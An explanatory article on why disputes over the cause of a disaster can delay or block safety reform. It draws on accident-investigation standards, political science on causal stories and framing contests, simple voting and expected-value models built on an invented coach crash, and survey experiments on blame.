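# Disputed causes and failed reform after disasters

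## What does it mean for the cause of a disaster to be disputed?

The cause of a disaster is disputed when investigators, the parties involved or the public hold rival accounts of what produced it, and each account has some supporters. This matters for public safety because people who want a new rule after a disaster usually argue from the cause. For example, they may argue that the government should regulate brakes because the brakes failed. If others can plausibly reply that the brakes were fine, the argument for that rule becomes much weaker, and the rule may come late or weakened, or not at all.

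People can easily dispute the cause of a disaster even when everyone tells the truth, as an invented example shows. A coach's brakes overheat and fade on the way down a mountain road, it leaves the road at a bend, and eleven passengers die. One account is that the driver stayed in a high gear and rode the brakes all the way down, which her training had warned her against. Another is that the manufacturer fitted brakes with so little reserve that they fade sooner than those of comparable coaches. A third is that the company running the coach had skipped an inspection and the linings had worn thin. All three accounts are true, and the coach would have stopped if any one of these things had been different.

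People can agree on every fact about a disaster and still dispute which one to call "the cause", because each candidate supports a different rule. If a vehicle with weak brakes crashes on a mountain road after a skipped inspection and a driver's error, the error is an argument for stricter licensing on mountain routes, the brakes for a binding standard for manufacturers, and the skipped inspection for compulsory checks with penalties for operators. Each rule would impose costs on a different party.

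Real accidents have even more causes to choose from. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, discusses a story of a fatal car accident that is only a few paragraphs long but has a causal chain of over 20 events and 30 causes. People pick out a few, favouring events that are close in time, abnormal or intentional. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood's account of causes helps explain why different people pick different ones. *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016) describes one ordinary sense of "cause" as something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else. Collingwood thought that for someone who can change nothing, there are no causes. A driving instructor, who can change how people use their gears, might therefore pick a different cause from an engineer, who can change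 the brakes.

### Immediate, contributing and systemic causes

The immediate cause of a disaster is the event or condition that directly produces the harm, here the fading of the brakes before the bend. A contributing cause is a condition that made the disaster more likely or worse but was not enough to produce it alone, such as the worn linings. A systemic cause is a feature of an organisation or a whole system rather than one person's conduct on one day. The depot's budget is a systemic cause if it makes skipped inspections normal, and it will still be in place when the next coach goes out. The categories overlap, since most systemic causes are also contributing ones.

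Investigators and lawyers mostly use the "but-for" test to decide whether something contributed to an accident. They ask whether the accident would still have happened without it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which in 2008 published a long study of how investigators reason about causes, uses a version of this test but points out that it counts too many things as contributing factors. Suppose a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, the train leaves ten minutes late, and it hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but nobody would learn anything about safety from listing the lateness as a factor.

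The test can also miss causes. If two hunters shoot the same person dead at the same instant, each can say that the victim would have died anyway. The legal scholar R. W. Wright proposed counting a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Under his test, each shot is a cause. But courts have not widely adopted it, according to the ATSB.

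### Cause, blame and liability

Finding the cause of a disaster does not settle whether anyone is to blame or legally liable. Blame depends on whether someone behaved worse than they should have, and legal liability depends on whether the law makes someone pay or face punishment. In 2002, investigators traced a large outbreak of *Pseudomonas* infections in Norway to contaminated mouth swabs. *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports that people still wanted to know who was responsible for the extent of the outbreak, whether faster action would have limited it, and whether anyone deserved punishment.

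In practice, people don't always keep these ideas separate. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. If the belt fell short of the legal standard, people may well call it a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, they blame the circumstances of the crash. This makes reform harder to argue for. Before a brake standard exists, the coach's weak brakes are legal, so they look less like a cause than they would if they violated a standard, and the case for introducing one looks weaker.

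The Australian Transport Safety Bureau normally avoids the word "cause" because lawyers and the public take it to imply blame. It prefers "contributing factor", and it declines to rank the factors in a crash because the parties would read a ranking as a division of blame.

### Three kinds of doubt

A disputed cause is different from an unknown one. If a coach burns out at the bottom of a ravine, the driver dies, and no device recorded what happened, the cause is unknown, though interested parties will often offer theories anyway. An honest investigator would report that nobody can estimate the probabilities. The ATSB tells its investigators not to write "unlikely" when they mean that they lack evidence. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* (Kundi, 2006) describes the same mistake in public health, where people tend to treat missing evidence for a causal link as evidence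 that there is no link.

In other cases there is evidence, but experts disagree about what it shows. For example, a wreck may survive with brake damage that fits both hard use and poor design, and engineers with nothing at stake may come to different conclusions about the cause. More testing may or may not settle the matter.

Another kind of dispute persists mainly because of who would pay for the fix. In such a dispute, independent engineers largely agree that the design was at fault, while the manufacturer's experts keep blaming the driver. *About Norms and Causes*, a study of crash reports written by drivers, found that drivers also tend to describe an accident in the way that minimises their own responsibility. In *Divya & Ors v Toyo Tire and Rubber Co. Ltd*, a British case about a fatal tyre blow-out on the M4 motorway, the injured passengers and the driver blamed a manufacturing defect,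 and the tyre maker blamed the driver for running over an object.

An interested party may be right, and it may know the machine better than anyone else. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) lets organisations whose products or employees were involved in an accident assist its investigation if they supply qualified technical staff, but they may not send lawyers or people who represent claimants or insurers. A fair way to tell whether the evidence is really divided, or whether the dispute comes only from the parties' interests, is to check whether people with nothing to gain or lose also disagree. This test works less well in fields where nearly every expert has worked for the industry.

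### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Several bodies may examine the same crash for different purposes. Accident investigators try to prevent another. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines one or more "probable causes" and issues safety recommendations, and its rules exclude any finding of rights, liabilities or blame. *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for air accident investigation set by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, also makes prevention the sole objective. Criminal investigators look for evidence of an offence, and courts decide on guilt or compensation. A political inquiry, such as a parliamentary committee or a national commission, usually looks at what the government did and what it should change.

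They also need different degrees of certainty. The percentages below come from the ATSB and are approximate, because judges have been very reluctant to put numbers on legal standards of proof.

| Who decides | What they decide | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigator | What contributed, and what would prevent a repeat | Above 66% at the ATSB; most agencies state no clear standard |
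| Coroner (Australia) | How a person died | Above 50%, with stronger evidence for graver findings |
| Civil court | Whether someone must pay | Above 50% |
| Criminal court | Whether someone is guilty | Beyond reasonable doubt; roughly 90% or more in US research |
| Political inquiry | What went wrong in policy | Usually no fixed standard |

Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that the coach's brake design contributed to the crash. A civil court could order the manufacturer to pay. An investigator using the Australian threshold could not call the design a contributing factor, but could still report it under another heading, which the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* calls an "other factor that increased risk". With the likelihood at 70%, the investigator would name the design as a contributing factor and a criminal court should still acquit. None of these findings contradicts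 the others, though the manufacturer could quote the acquittal as if it cleared the brakes. (Bare statistics would not be enough in any case. If 51% of failures in one type of engine came from a manufacturing fault, that alone would not show that the next failure did.)

Courts apply the percentage to the relationship between a condition and the accident itself, while the ATSB applies it to each link in the chain, asking only whether each factor probably contributed to the next. Suppose investigators think there is a 70% chance that the depot's budget led to the skipped inspection, and the same chance that the skipped inspection led to the worn linings and that the worn linings led to the crash. Every link passes the ATSB's threshold. But if the budget could have mattered only through this chain, the chance that it contributed to the crash is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and a civil court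 would reject it as a cause.

The ATSB has had to defend this method before an Australian parliamentary committee, and parties to investigations have misread it. After a Metro 23 aircraft crashed at Lockhart River in Queensland, the head of Australia's aviation regulator objected that weaknesses in the regulator's oversight had not directly caused the errors on the flight deck, although the ATSB had not claimed that they did.

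The ATSB works this way because of a dilemma that affects any reform. Broad, systemic findings can prevent the most accidents, but they are the hardest to prove because they are furthest removed from the crash. An investigator who insists on a direct connection will mostly identify pilots' actions and broken parts. The ATSB often meets people who refuse to change something because it "did not directly contribute" to the accident, even when the hazard plainly remains.

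Two courts can disagree about the cause of a disaster even when they try the same charge. When Air France flight 447 fell into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, French accident investigators found that the crew had stalled the aircraft after mishandling a problem with iced-up sensors. In 2023 a criminal court cleared Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. It found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies on the same charge and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The courts disagreed about whether the companies' failings had led to the crash. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest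 court, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

Political inquiries do not always report in time to shape new rules. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that the September 11 commission began work more than a year after the attacks and reported after Congress had passed the Patriot Act and the government had set up the Department of Homeland Security.

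### Focusing events, kinds of measure and failed reform

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws public and political attention to a problem and may create an opportunity for new policy. Birkland's narrower definition requires the event to be rare, to affect a particular place or community, and for officials and the public to learn of it at the same time. In the 2019 paper, he abandoned his earlier assumption that such events make causes clearer, because more attention and information often just produce more "causal stories", the policy scholars' term for accounts of who or what is at fault. The attention is also short-lived, so opponents of a change can gain simply by delaying it.

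How much a dispute over the cause matters depends on the measure proposed. A cause-specific measure prevents harm only if a particular suspected cause is real. After a coach crashes on a hill, for example, redesigning its brakes achieves little if they were sound. A cause-independent measure helps whichever account is right, such as seat belts for passengers, a gravel escape lane at the foot of the hill, or a recorder that stores the driver's last actions. Investigators often find opportunities for such measures. After a Boeing 747 overran a runway in Bangkok in 1999, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) identified weaknesses in how the airline prepared cabin crew for emergencies, which had not contributed to the accident but were still worth fixing. The distinction is not sharp, since stricter inspections aimed at careless operators might also reveal a bad design.

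Reform can fail in four ways. Suppose that after the coach crash campaigners propose a braking standard for all coaches. The government may never adopt it, may adopt it only after years of argument over the wreck, may narrow it (for example, to new vehicles or to the model that crashed), or may adopt it in full and later repeal it. Delay is the hardest of these to judge, because complicated rules take time even when nobody disputes anything. Birkland looks for an event's effects in the two years after it, which gives a rough guide to what counts as late.

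A reform "fails" in this sense when campaigners do not get what they asked for, but they may have asked for the wrong thing. If the brakes were sound and the driver's choice of gear explains the crash, the country loses nothing when an expensive braking standard never leaves committee. A reform can also fail while passengers become safer, if the manufacturer strengthens its brakes without being told to.

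## How can a dispute over the cause stop a reform?

A dispute over the cause can stop a reform by splitting its supporters between different fixes or by outlasting public attention. It can also leave a regulator without enough evidence to defend a rule in court, and it gives officials a respectable reason to wait.

### Stone's causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone gave the classic account of causal stories in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). She argued that people see a bad condition as bad luck, rather than a political problem, until they believe that human action caused it and could change it. She sorted causal stories by whether anyone controlled the harmful action and whether anyone intended the result. The examples below are invented variations on the coach crash.

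| | Someone meant the result | Nobody meant the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone controlled the action** | Intentional: the manufacturer knew the brakes would fade and sold the coach anyway | Inadvertent: the operator cut the depot's budget and did not foresee the missed inspections |
| **Nobody controlled the action directly** | Mechanical: the gearbox stayed in a high gear to save fuel, as its makers had programmed it to | Accidental: a rock fell onto the road |

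People can disagree about which type an event belongs to. *Developing Causal Stories*, a section of a public administration textbook, describes Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. Someone sent the alert by mistake, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system. The mistake is a reason for better training, while the flaw is a reason for new software.

Merry's *Framing a Disaster in Multiple Media* summarises Stone's view that people tend to call for government intervention when they attribute a problem to purposeful human action, but not when they attribute it to an accident. On this view, naming a guilty party also helps advocates find allies, because it indicates whom to punish and whom to trust with fixing the problem.

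Opponents of a rule therefore gain if the public sees the harm as an accident. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022), a theoretical paper, models a similar idea mathematically. In its model, a public outcome *y* depends only on the government's policy, but people may not realise this. Each person adopts a narrative, which is a set *S* of things she holds responsible for the outcome. She then forms her beliefs from *p*(*y* | *x*<sub>*S*</sub>), the long-run probability of each outcome given the state of the things in *S*, and so treats a correlation as a cause. If *S* contains only the policy, she is right. If it contains only the power of certain social groups, she wrongly holds those groups responsible. If *S* is empty, the expression becomes *p*(*y*), which is the same whatever the government does. This is the paper's "denialist" narrative, and someone who believes it has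 no reason to support any rule. If opponents of a braking standard can persuade people that crashes just happen, they don't need to prove that something else caused the crash.

Stone also argued that complex explanations do badly in politics. When a harm comes from a whole system, or from many decisions over many years, there is no single point of control, so there is no obvious party to take responsibility and no obvious thing to repair. An investigator who attributes the coach crash to the driver's choice of gear, the thin linings and the weak brake design together gives the most accurate explanation, but it is also the hardest to turn into legislation.

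The evidence that a dispute over the cause can stop a reform is mixed. After Hurricane Katrina, Michael Brown, the head of the US federal emergency agency, had to resign and was vilified by members of Congress at a hearing. But the House committee's final report in February 2006 described a "national failure" at every level. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008), in *Conclusions*, suggest that this probably relieved any agency or official who had feared the committee's criticism. They also record an overhaul of policy on health, employment and emergency planning after the storm, so spreading the blame did not prevent reform.

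Policy does not always follow the explanation that dominates the news. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces how journalists at two newspapers explained the persistence of measles after a vaccine became available. At first they treated the disease as an accident of nature. Later they blamed people who didn't understand the value of vaccination and politicians who hadn't foreseen the effects of budget cuts. Later still, they blamed people who deliberately spread misinformation. Stone considered blaming intentional causes typically conservative. But as the coverage shifted toward intentional causes, vaccination policy became more liberal, with a larger federal role in providing vaccines.

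### Framing contests and the study of 15 crises

After a disaster, people usually disagree about what caused it, how serious it was and what should change. Researchers call this a framing contest. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell searched 15 such contests for factors that might explain what happens to politicians and policies after a crisis. Their 2008 closing chapter in a book of case studies sets out 14 crises side by side, including the September 11 attacks, the loss of two space shuttles and the collapse of a banquet hall in Israel.

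The cases in the book were not chosen for systematic comparison, and each contributor used their own analytical framework. Boin and colleagues say that they therefore cannot draw general conclusions, and they use the cases only to suggest hypotheses. Their findings on what accompanies policy change are also best read as hypotheses, because the crises are few and differ in many ways.

Boin and colleagues classify seven of the 14 crises as leading to reform of a whole policy or something larger. Six led only to "fine tuning", meaning adjustments to procedures, and the banquet hall collapse led to no change. Most leaders preferred to defend existing policies and institutions. Boin and colleagues suspect that reform tends to come when fine tuning alone is politically unsustainable, for example because the public or a powerful coalition will not accept it. This is close to circular, since the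 best sign that fine tuning was unsustainable is that the government went further.

Their other suggestions are easier to test. New leaders have less of a record to defend and may welcome a wide investigation. Politicians fight harder over blame when an election is near. Policy change also seems more likely when a proposal already exists. The largest policy change after the 2004 Madrid bombings was the withdrawal of Spanish troops from Iraq, which the opposition had promised beforehand and carried out after winning the election.

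Blaming outsiders can protect existing policy, but it doesn't always. When German terrorists seized West Germany's embassy in Stockholm in 1975, Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, could sidestep police calls for much stronger counter-terrorism forces, partly because the dispute was between Germans. Foreigners also carried out the September 11 attacks, but the United States overhauled its domestic security system afterward.

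Boin and colleagues explain why deeper causes provoke more argument. They say that experts can usually find the direct cause of a technological failure quickly, and that it is often easy to fix by redesigning the part or firing the operator. Modern inquiries also examine deeper causes, such as budgets, rules and organisational culture. A commission can tell a convincing story about these, but existing theories cannot prove it, and the proposed reforms often have no clear connection to the cause. As the chapter puts it, "The laws of physics do not apply to second-order causalities." Opponents of a reform can then offer an alternative account that is just as convincing. Australia's accident investigators face the same difficulty with their systemic findings.

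An independent inquiry does not reliably overcome a dispute over the cause. Boin and colleagues compared eight inquiries and judged that five had affected policy. Two of the eight looked almost identical, one in Ontario after contaminated drinking water poisoned people in the town of Walkerton, and one in Israel after the banquet hall collapsed. A judge led each expert inquiry, neither process was very political, neither government tried to obstruct it, and both reports were severe. Ontario made major changes to its water laws, but Israel made no policy change, although its commission had called for major restructuring. Reform can also fail for reasons unrelated to any dispute about the cause. Boin and colleagues suggest, for example, that security and defence issues overshadowed the collapse in Israel.

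Boin, 't Hart and McConnell recommend that commissions focus on establishing direct causes authoritatively and leave the debate over reform to elected politicians. A commission that followed this advice after the coach crash would explain why the brakes faded and leave the depot's budget to parliament. Its report would be harder to attack, but advocates of wider reform would find it less useful.

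### Accounts that come before the evidence

Many people involved in a framing contest decide what caused the disaster long before any inquiry reports. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and more than 200 million gallons of oil escaped over the next three months. Merry analysed environmental groups' emails, press releases, blog posts and testimony to Congress, and found that the groups assigned blame before the full details were known, using causal stories they already had. She calls this "blame-casting".

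Groups have good reasons to assign blame early. An opportunity for new policy can close at any time, and a group that waits for the investigation may miss it. The group has also probably tried out its story already, in fundraising or earlier campaigns. Merry expects groups to protect themselves by keeping their claims general, for instance by stressing an oil company's poor safety record and the risks of drilling rather than the exact sequence of events on the rig. A group that blames early may turn out to be right, but it will find it awkward to change its story later because its opponents and its own members will notice the inconsistency. Merry studied only environmental groups, though she thinks politicians and party leaders are likely to behave in the same way.

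Companies offer their own accounts of the cause. In *Business and Political Dimensions in Disaster Management* (2000), Birkland and Nath treated the aftermath of a corporate disaster as both a management problem and a political contest between the firm's account of the cause and those of its critics. In the Gulf, BP operated the rig, Transocean owned it and Halliburton had supplied the cement for the well. All three faced possible liability that could run into billions of dollars, so each had reason to prefer an account that blamed someone else's work.

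An argument over blame can also keep the cause in dispute by discouraging people from giving evidence. Resodihardjo (2023), in *Blame Games*, points out that people are less willing to discuss their mistakes if they expect to lose their jobs for it. The depot mechanic who knows why nobody inspected the coach may therefore say nothing. She also describes the problem of "many hands", which arises when several levels of government share responsibility with private partners. Each can plausibly blame another, and the focus often shifts to whoever carried out the policy because it is hard to establish who made it.

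Officials sometimes admit fault when one would expect them to deny it. Norway's foreign minister and Finland's prime minister admitted government errors after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed many Scandinavian tourists. According to Boin and colleagues, they suffered less political damage than Swedish ministers who tried to avoid blame.

### Supporters split between fixes

A reform can fail even when most legislators want one, if they disagree about what caused the disaster. Suppose a legislature of 100 members needs 51 votes to pass a rule. After the coach crash, 45 members blame weak brakes and support a braking standard. Another 40 blame skipped inspections and support compulsory checks. The remaining 15 are undecided and vote against both. If each camp supports only its own fix, the braking standard gets 45 votes and the checks get 40, so both fail even though 85 members want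 a new rule.

The braking standard needs votes from six of the undecided members to pass, and the checks need 11. An opponent can therefore block both rules by keeping ten of the 15 undecided, without convincing anyone that the brakes were sound. This is one reason why some companies deliberately encourage doubt. If the voting rule instead required only a simple majority of the votes cast, and the undecided members abstained, the braking standard would pass by 45 to 40.

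The two camps could combine both fixes in one bill, which would pass with 85 votes if all their members preferred both fixes to neither. Whether they do depends on the costs. Suppose every member values preventing future crashes at 10 units and each fix costs 4. Members of each camp think only their own fix would work, so they value the package at 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 and vote for it. An undecided member who gives each cause a 30% chance expects a benefit of only 3 from either fix, which is less than its cost, so she still votes no. She would support the braking standard if she came to think weak brakes were more than 40% likely to be the cause.

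If each fix costs 6, the package fails because all 85 would rather have nothing. Members of each camp still value their own fix at 10 − 6 = 4, but they value the package at 10 − 6 − 6 = −2 because they must also pay for a fix they consider useless.

| Proposal | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Braking standard alone | 45 | Fails |
| Compulsory checks alone | 40 | Fails |
| Both, when each costs 4 | 85 | Passes |
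| Both, when each costs 6 | 0 | Fails |

Even a cheap package can fail if some members object to the other camp's fix for reasons unrelated to the cause. Suppose 25 of the 40 members who support checks have brake factories in their districts and will not accept any braking standard. The package still passes, with 45 + 15 = 60 votes. But if ten of the 45 who support the braking standard also refuse to accept inspections, because they want to protect coach operators, the package gets 35 + 15 = 50 votes and fails by one.

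The order of votes can also defeat a package. Suppose someone moves to delete the checks from the cheap bill. The 45 members who believe in cause A vote for the deletion because they think checks are a waste of money, and the 15 undecided members join them because they dislike the bill's cost. The deletion passes with 60 votes. The other camp then abandons the bill, and the rest of it fails with 45. The 45 could save the bill by voting to keep the checks, but only if they foresee this outcome before they vote on the deletion.

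All these calculations assume that each camp thinks the other is wrong about the cause. In the original coach crash, both camps were right, because the coach would have stopped if either fault had been absent. Members who understood this could choose the cheaper fix, though they would still argue over who should pay.

Real legislatures often have more than two fixes to choose from. According to Merry, Stone noted that people could attribute drunk-driving deaths to the drivers, the design of vehicles, unsafe roads, lax policing, or the bars that served the drinks. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* discusses a drunk 18-year-old who dies on a sharp curve after breaking up with his girlfriend, and treats it as an advantage that different communities can each learn a different lesson from his death. Road engineers and parents can act on their lessons separately, but in a legislature the same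 variety splits the votes among several fixes. *Addressing the policy cacophony does not require more evidence*, an article on obesity policy, warns that advocates can come to care more about promoting their own view of a problem than about finding the most effective response to it.

### Attention fades while the inquiry runs

An inquiry into a disputed cause takes time, and the public may lose interest before it ends. The 2002 Elbe floods in Germany got about three weeks of intense coverage, and their political importance fell sharply after the election that followed. Boin and colleagues observe that the pressure a crisis puts on leaders usually weakens as new issues arise and journalists look for other stories.

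Arguments about blame may fade even while the danger continues. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) used a language model to classify newspaper headlines about the 2026 measles outbreak in Bangladesh. The share of headlines assigning blame was 12%, 8%, 12% and 3% in the outbreak's four successive phases, and the last phase had only one such headline. The model tended to miss headlines that assigned blame, so the true shares may be higher. Of the 37 headlines classified as assigning blame, 32 blamed failures of policy or programmes, such as vaccine shortages, and five named individual politicians.

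Campaigners can slow the loss of public interest. Merry notes that repeating one causal story bores the public, so groups also use a disaster to criticise related harms. After the oil spill, for example, they could criticise the clean-up and then Congress's failure to pass new laws. An inquiry can also revive a story, and Boin and colleagues describe commission chairs who use public hearings and interim reports to keep journalists interested. A long investigation therefore need not end public interest, but advocates of a rule may need a second burst of attention to get it passed.

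### The rule might not survive in court

When a regulatory agency rather than a legislature makes a reform, it may have to defend its reasons in court. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a new workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted exposure from ten parts per million to one, but it had not shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit. Under the leading opinion, the agency had to make that finding and support it with evidence, though not with scientific certainty.

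A dispute over the cause makes it harder for a regulator to defend the finding behind a new rule. If a transport regulator proposed a braking standard after a coach crash, the manufacturer's lawyers could cite every expert who blamed the driver. Even before anyone sues, a regulator that expects to lose in court may delay the rule for years to collect more data, or limit it to the one model whose brakes it has tested.

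The requirement that regulators justify their decisions can also protect an existing rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the US car safety regulator for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without adequately explaining why. Doubt about the evidence therefore tends to keep existing rules in place. After a new kind of disaster there is often no existing rule, so doubt tends to prevent one from being made.

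### Officials wait for the report

Officials can also cite an open inquiry as a reason to delay, which is sometimes sensible. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that weak brakes caused a crash. A braking standard would cost 4 units. It would bring a benefit of 10 units if weak brakes were the cause and no benefit otherwise. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. If she waits for a report that settles the question, she pays for the standard only if the brakes were at fault, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3.

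But this calculation assumes that the legislature will still be willing to act when the report arrives. If the chance of that is one in three, waiting is no better than acting now, and if the chance is lower, waiting is worse. The calculation also leaves out any crashes that happen in the meantime, and it assumes that the report will settle what the cause was, which it may not do when the cause is already in dispute.

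Officials may have less honorable reasons for waiting. Resodihardjo lists appointing an inquiry as one of the ways people respond to blame. Boin and colleagues describe leaders who publicly promise to learn from a crisis while using their procedural powers to slow reform. Views of an inquiry can change with a person's job. After dioxin contaminated food in Belgium in 1999, opposition parties demanded a broad parliamentary inquiry. Some of them joined the government a few weeks later and then tried to narrow the inquiry.

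Whether it is useful to wait for an inquiry's report can depend on the terms of reference, which define what the inquiry may examine. If the inquiry into the coach crash may examine only the driver's conduct, the official will not learn from its report whether the brakes were at fault.

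## Do people want less reform when they doubt the cause?

People sometimes want less reform when they doubt the cause. The most direct evidence comes from environmental policy, where people support regulation less if they think scientists disagree. But there is stronger evidence from several kinds of disaster that people choose the cause that suits their existing politics. Doubt may also lead people to want a different rule as much as they wanted the first, although researchers have barely tested this.

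These three possibilities are hard to tell apart in a poll. Suppose that after the coach crash, 80% of people who are sure the brakes failed want a braking standard, but only 30% of people who doubt it do. Doubt may have made people less willing to support the standard. Or people who dislike regulation may have opposed the standard from the start and blamed the driver because that gave them a reason to reject it. Or the doubters may want reform as much as anyone but prefer compulsory inspections, which the pollster didn't ask about.

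To tell these apart, a researcher has to create the doubt herself. She could randomly assign people to read an article in which engineers disagree about the brakes or one in which they agree. With random assignment, people's earlier opinions can't explain a large difference between the groups. She would also have to ask about every plausible fix, or she would mistake people who now prefer a different fix for people who want less reform.

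### Doubt and support for a rule

In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental policy, regardless of people's socioeconomic background. This is good evidence that doubt can reduce demand for a rule, but the doubt in the experiment came from scientists. After a crash, the public often hears doubt from a manufacturer or a politician, and may take it less seriously.

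Ordinary surveys find the same pattern. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011) found in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions about scientific agreement* that Americans who thought scientists disagreed about global warming were less likely to support climate policy. McCright (2013) largely confirmed this with national data from March 2012, but also found that people's political orientation influenced how much agreement they perceived. Some people's existing opposition to climate policy may therefore lead them to believe that scientists disagree.

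Doubt had no visible effect in a recent experiment on guns. *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion on gun reform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by the political scientist Anil Menon and two colleagues. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 3,000 American adults, most of whom first read about a fictional mass shooting. Some also read that a Republican politician had blamed mental illness and violent criminals. Reading this did not significantly change support for any of six gun policies, even among Republicans.

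But the politician's statement, which repeated a familiar argument, didn't change what people thought caused shootings either. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if people did change their minds about the cause.

The survey also suggests that a rival cause may do little to reduce support for a reform, because people can believe a disaster has several causes. Among people who read no story, more than 80% considered mental illness a significant contributor to gun violence, and 56% wanted to ban bump stocks, which make a gun fire faster. Even if everyone who did not blame mental illness supported the ban, they would account for less than 20 of those 56 percentage points, so most supporters of the ban also blamed mental illness.

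### People choose the cause that suits them

In May 2006 Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked Americans whom they blamed for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. A nationally representative sample of 397 adults ranked seven public officials by how much blame each deserved, according to *Assigning Blame* (2006), a summary of the study by the research consortium START. Malhotra and Kuo varied whether people saw the officials' parties, job titles or both. Seeing the parties made people more likely to blame officials from the party they opposed.

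More encouragingly, Malhotra (2008) found in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* that Republicans and Democrats changed their views in the same direction when they learned what job each official held. So people's politics influenced whom they blamed but didn't make them ignore relevant facts. The experiment was about blame, so we can't tell from it whether those who changed their minds also wanted a different reform.

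In *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution*, Haider-Markel and Joslyn (2001) studied how the wording of a question affects where people place blame for a mass shooting. They surveyed 490 adults in Kansas shortly after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, and asked who or what was most to blame. Some people first heard that many others blamed weak gun laws, and some heard that many blamed violence in the media. A comparison group heard neither.

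| What people heard first | Blamed guns or gun laws | Blamed media violence | Blamed parents or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 3.4% | 8.8% | 40.5% |
| Many people blame weak gun laws | 16.9% | 6.9% | 45.0% |
| Many people blame media violence | 1.3% | 25.9% | 47.5% |

A single sentence therefore increased blame for guns by 13.5 percentage points and blame for the media by about 17. The suggestion about gun laws had a statistically significant effect only among Democrats, while the one about the media clearly influenced Republicans but not Democrats. Haider-Markel and Joslyn concluded that such messages mostly reinforce what partisans already tend to think. The evidence for that is limited, because the groups were small and the estimated effect of the gun suggestion on Republicans was also positive, so it may have influenced them too.

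The Columbine survey had no questions about support for gun laws, though people sometimes cite this research as evidence that blaming guns for a shooting increases support for gun control. The same article reports a separate Kansas survey, done before the shooting, that included a question about a law allowing people to carry concealed handguns. It compared the effects of an argument about the right to self-defence and one about public safety, neither of which dealt with the cause of a shooting. The estimated chance that someone strongly opposed the law was 41% after the self-defence argument and 60% after the public safety argument.

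Politicians may also choose causes to suit their policies. In a Gallup poll taken days after Columbine, 20% of Americans blamed the killers' parents and families and only 1% blamed guns. Yet Democrats in Congress blamed weak gun laws and Republicans blamed violent entertainment. Haider-Markel and Joslyn suggest that both parties preferred causes they already had policies to address.

A later study by the same two researchers found that gun owners were more likely than other people to blame mass shootings on something other than weak gun laws. WKMS (2017), a US public radio station, reported that the researchers attributed this to motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want. A more innocent possibility is that people who don't own guns pay more attention to the fact that a shooter needs one. This is hard to rule out because researchers can't randomly assign gun ownership.

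Opinions about the origin of COVID-19 similarly reflect both partisanship and responses to news. Morning Consult's *Record-High Share of Americans Believe the Coronavirus Leaked From Chinese Lab* (2023) found that 72% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats believed that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Amid heavy news coverage of the theory, these shares had risen by five points among Republicans and ten among Democrats since a survey in late February.

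The influence of politics on blame is the best supported of the three findings, because these studies cover a hurricane, school shootings and a pandemic, and include randomised experiments as well as polls. However, most of them measured people's party or whether they owned a gun, rather than which policy they wanted before the disaster.

### COVID-19 and the choice of fix

Two experiments from 2020 come closer to testing whether people want a different policy when they are given a different cause. *Framing the Origins of Covid-19* (Bolsen and Palm, 2020) surveyed 1,071 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some read that the virus had jumped naturally from animals to humans, some that it may have leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and some read both accounts. A comparison group read nothing.

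The researchers combined four questions into a seven-point scale, on which a higher score meant a stronger belief that the virus came from a laboratory. The laboratory article raised the average score by 0.40 points and the animal article lowered it by 0.33. Reading both raised it by 0.24, but that difference could have been due to chance.

On seven-point scales, each extra point of belief in a laboratory origin was associated with 0.63 points more support for penalising China and 0.22 points less support for government spending on research into animal coronaviruses. If the beliefs caused these preferences, the laboratory article would have raised support for penalties by 0.40 × 0.63, or about 0.25 points, and cut support for research spending by 0.40 × 0.22, or about 0.09 points.

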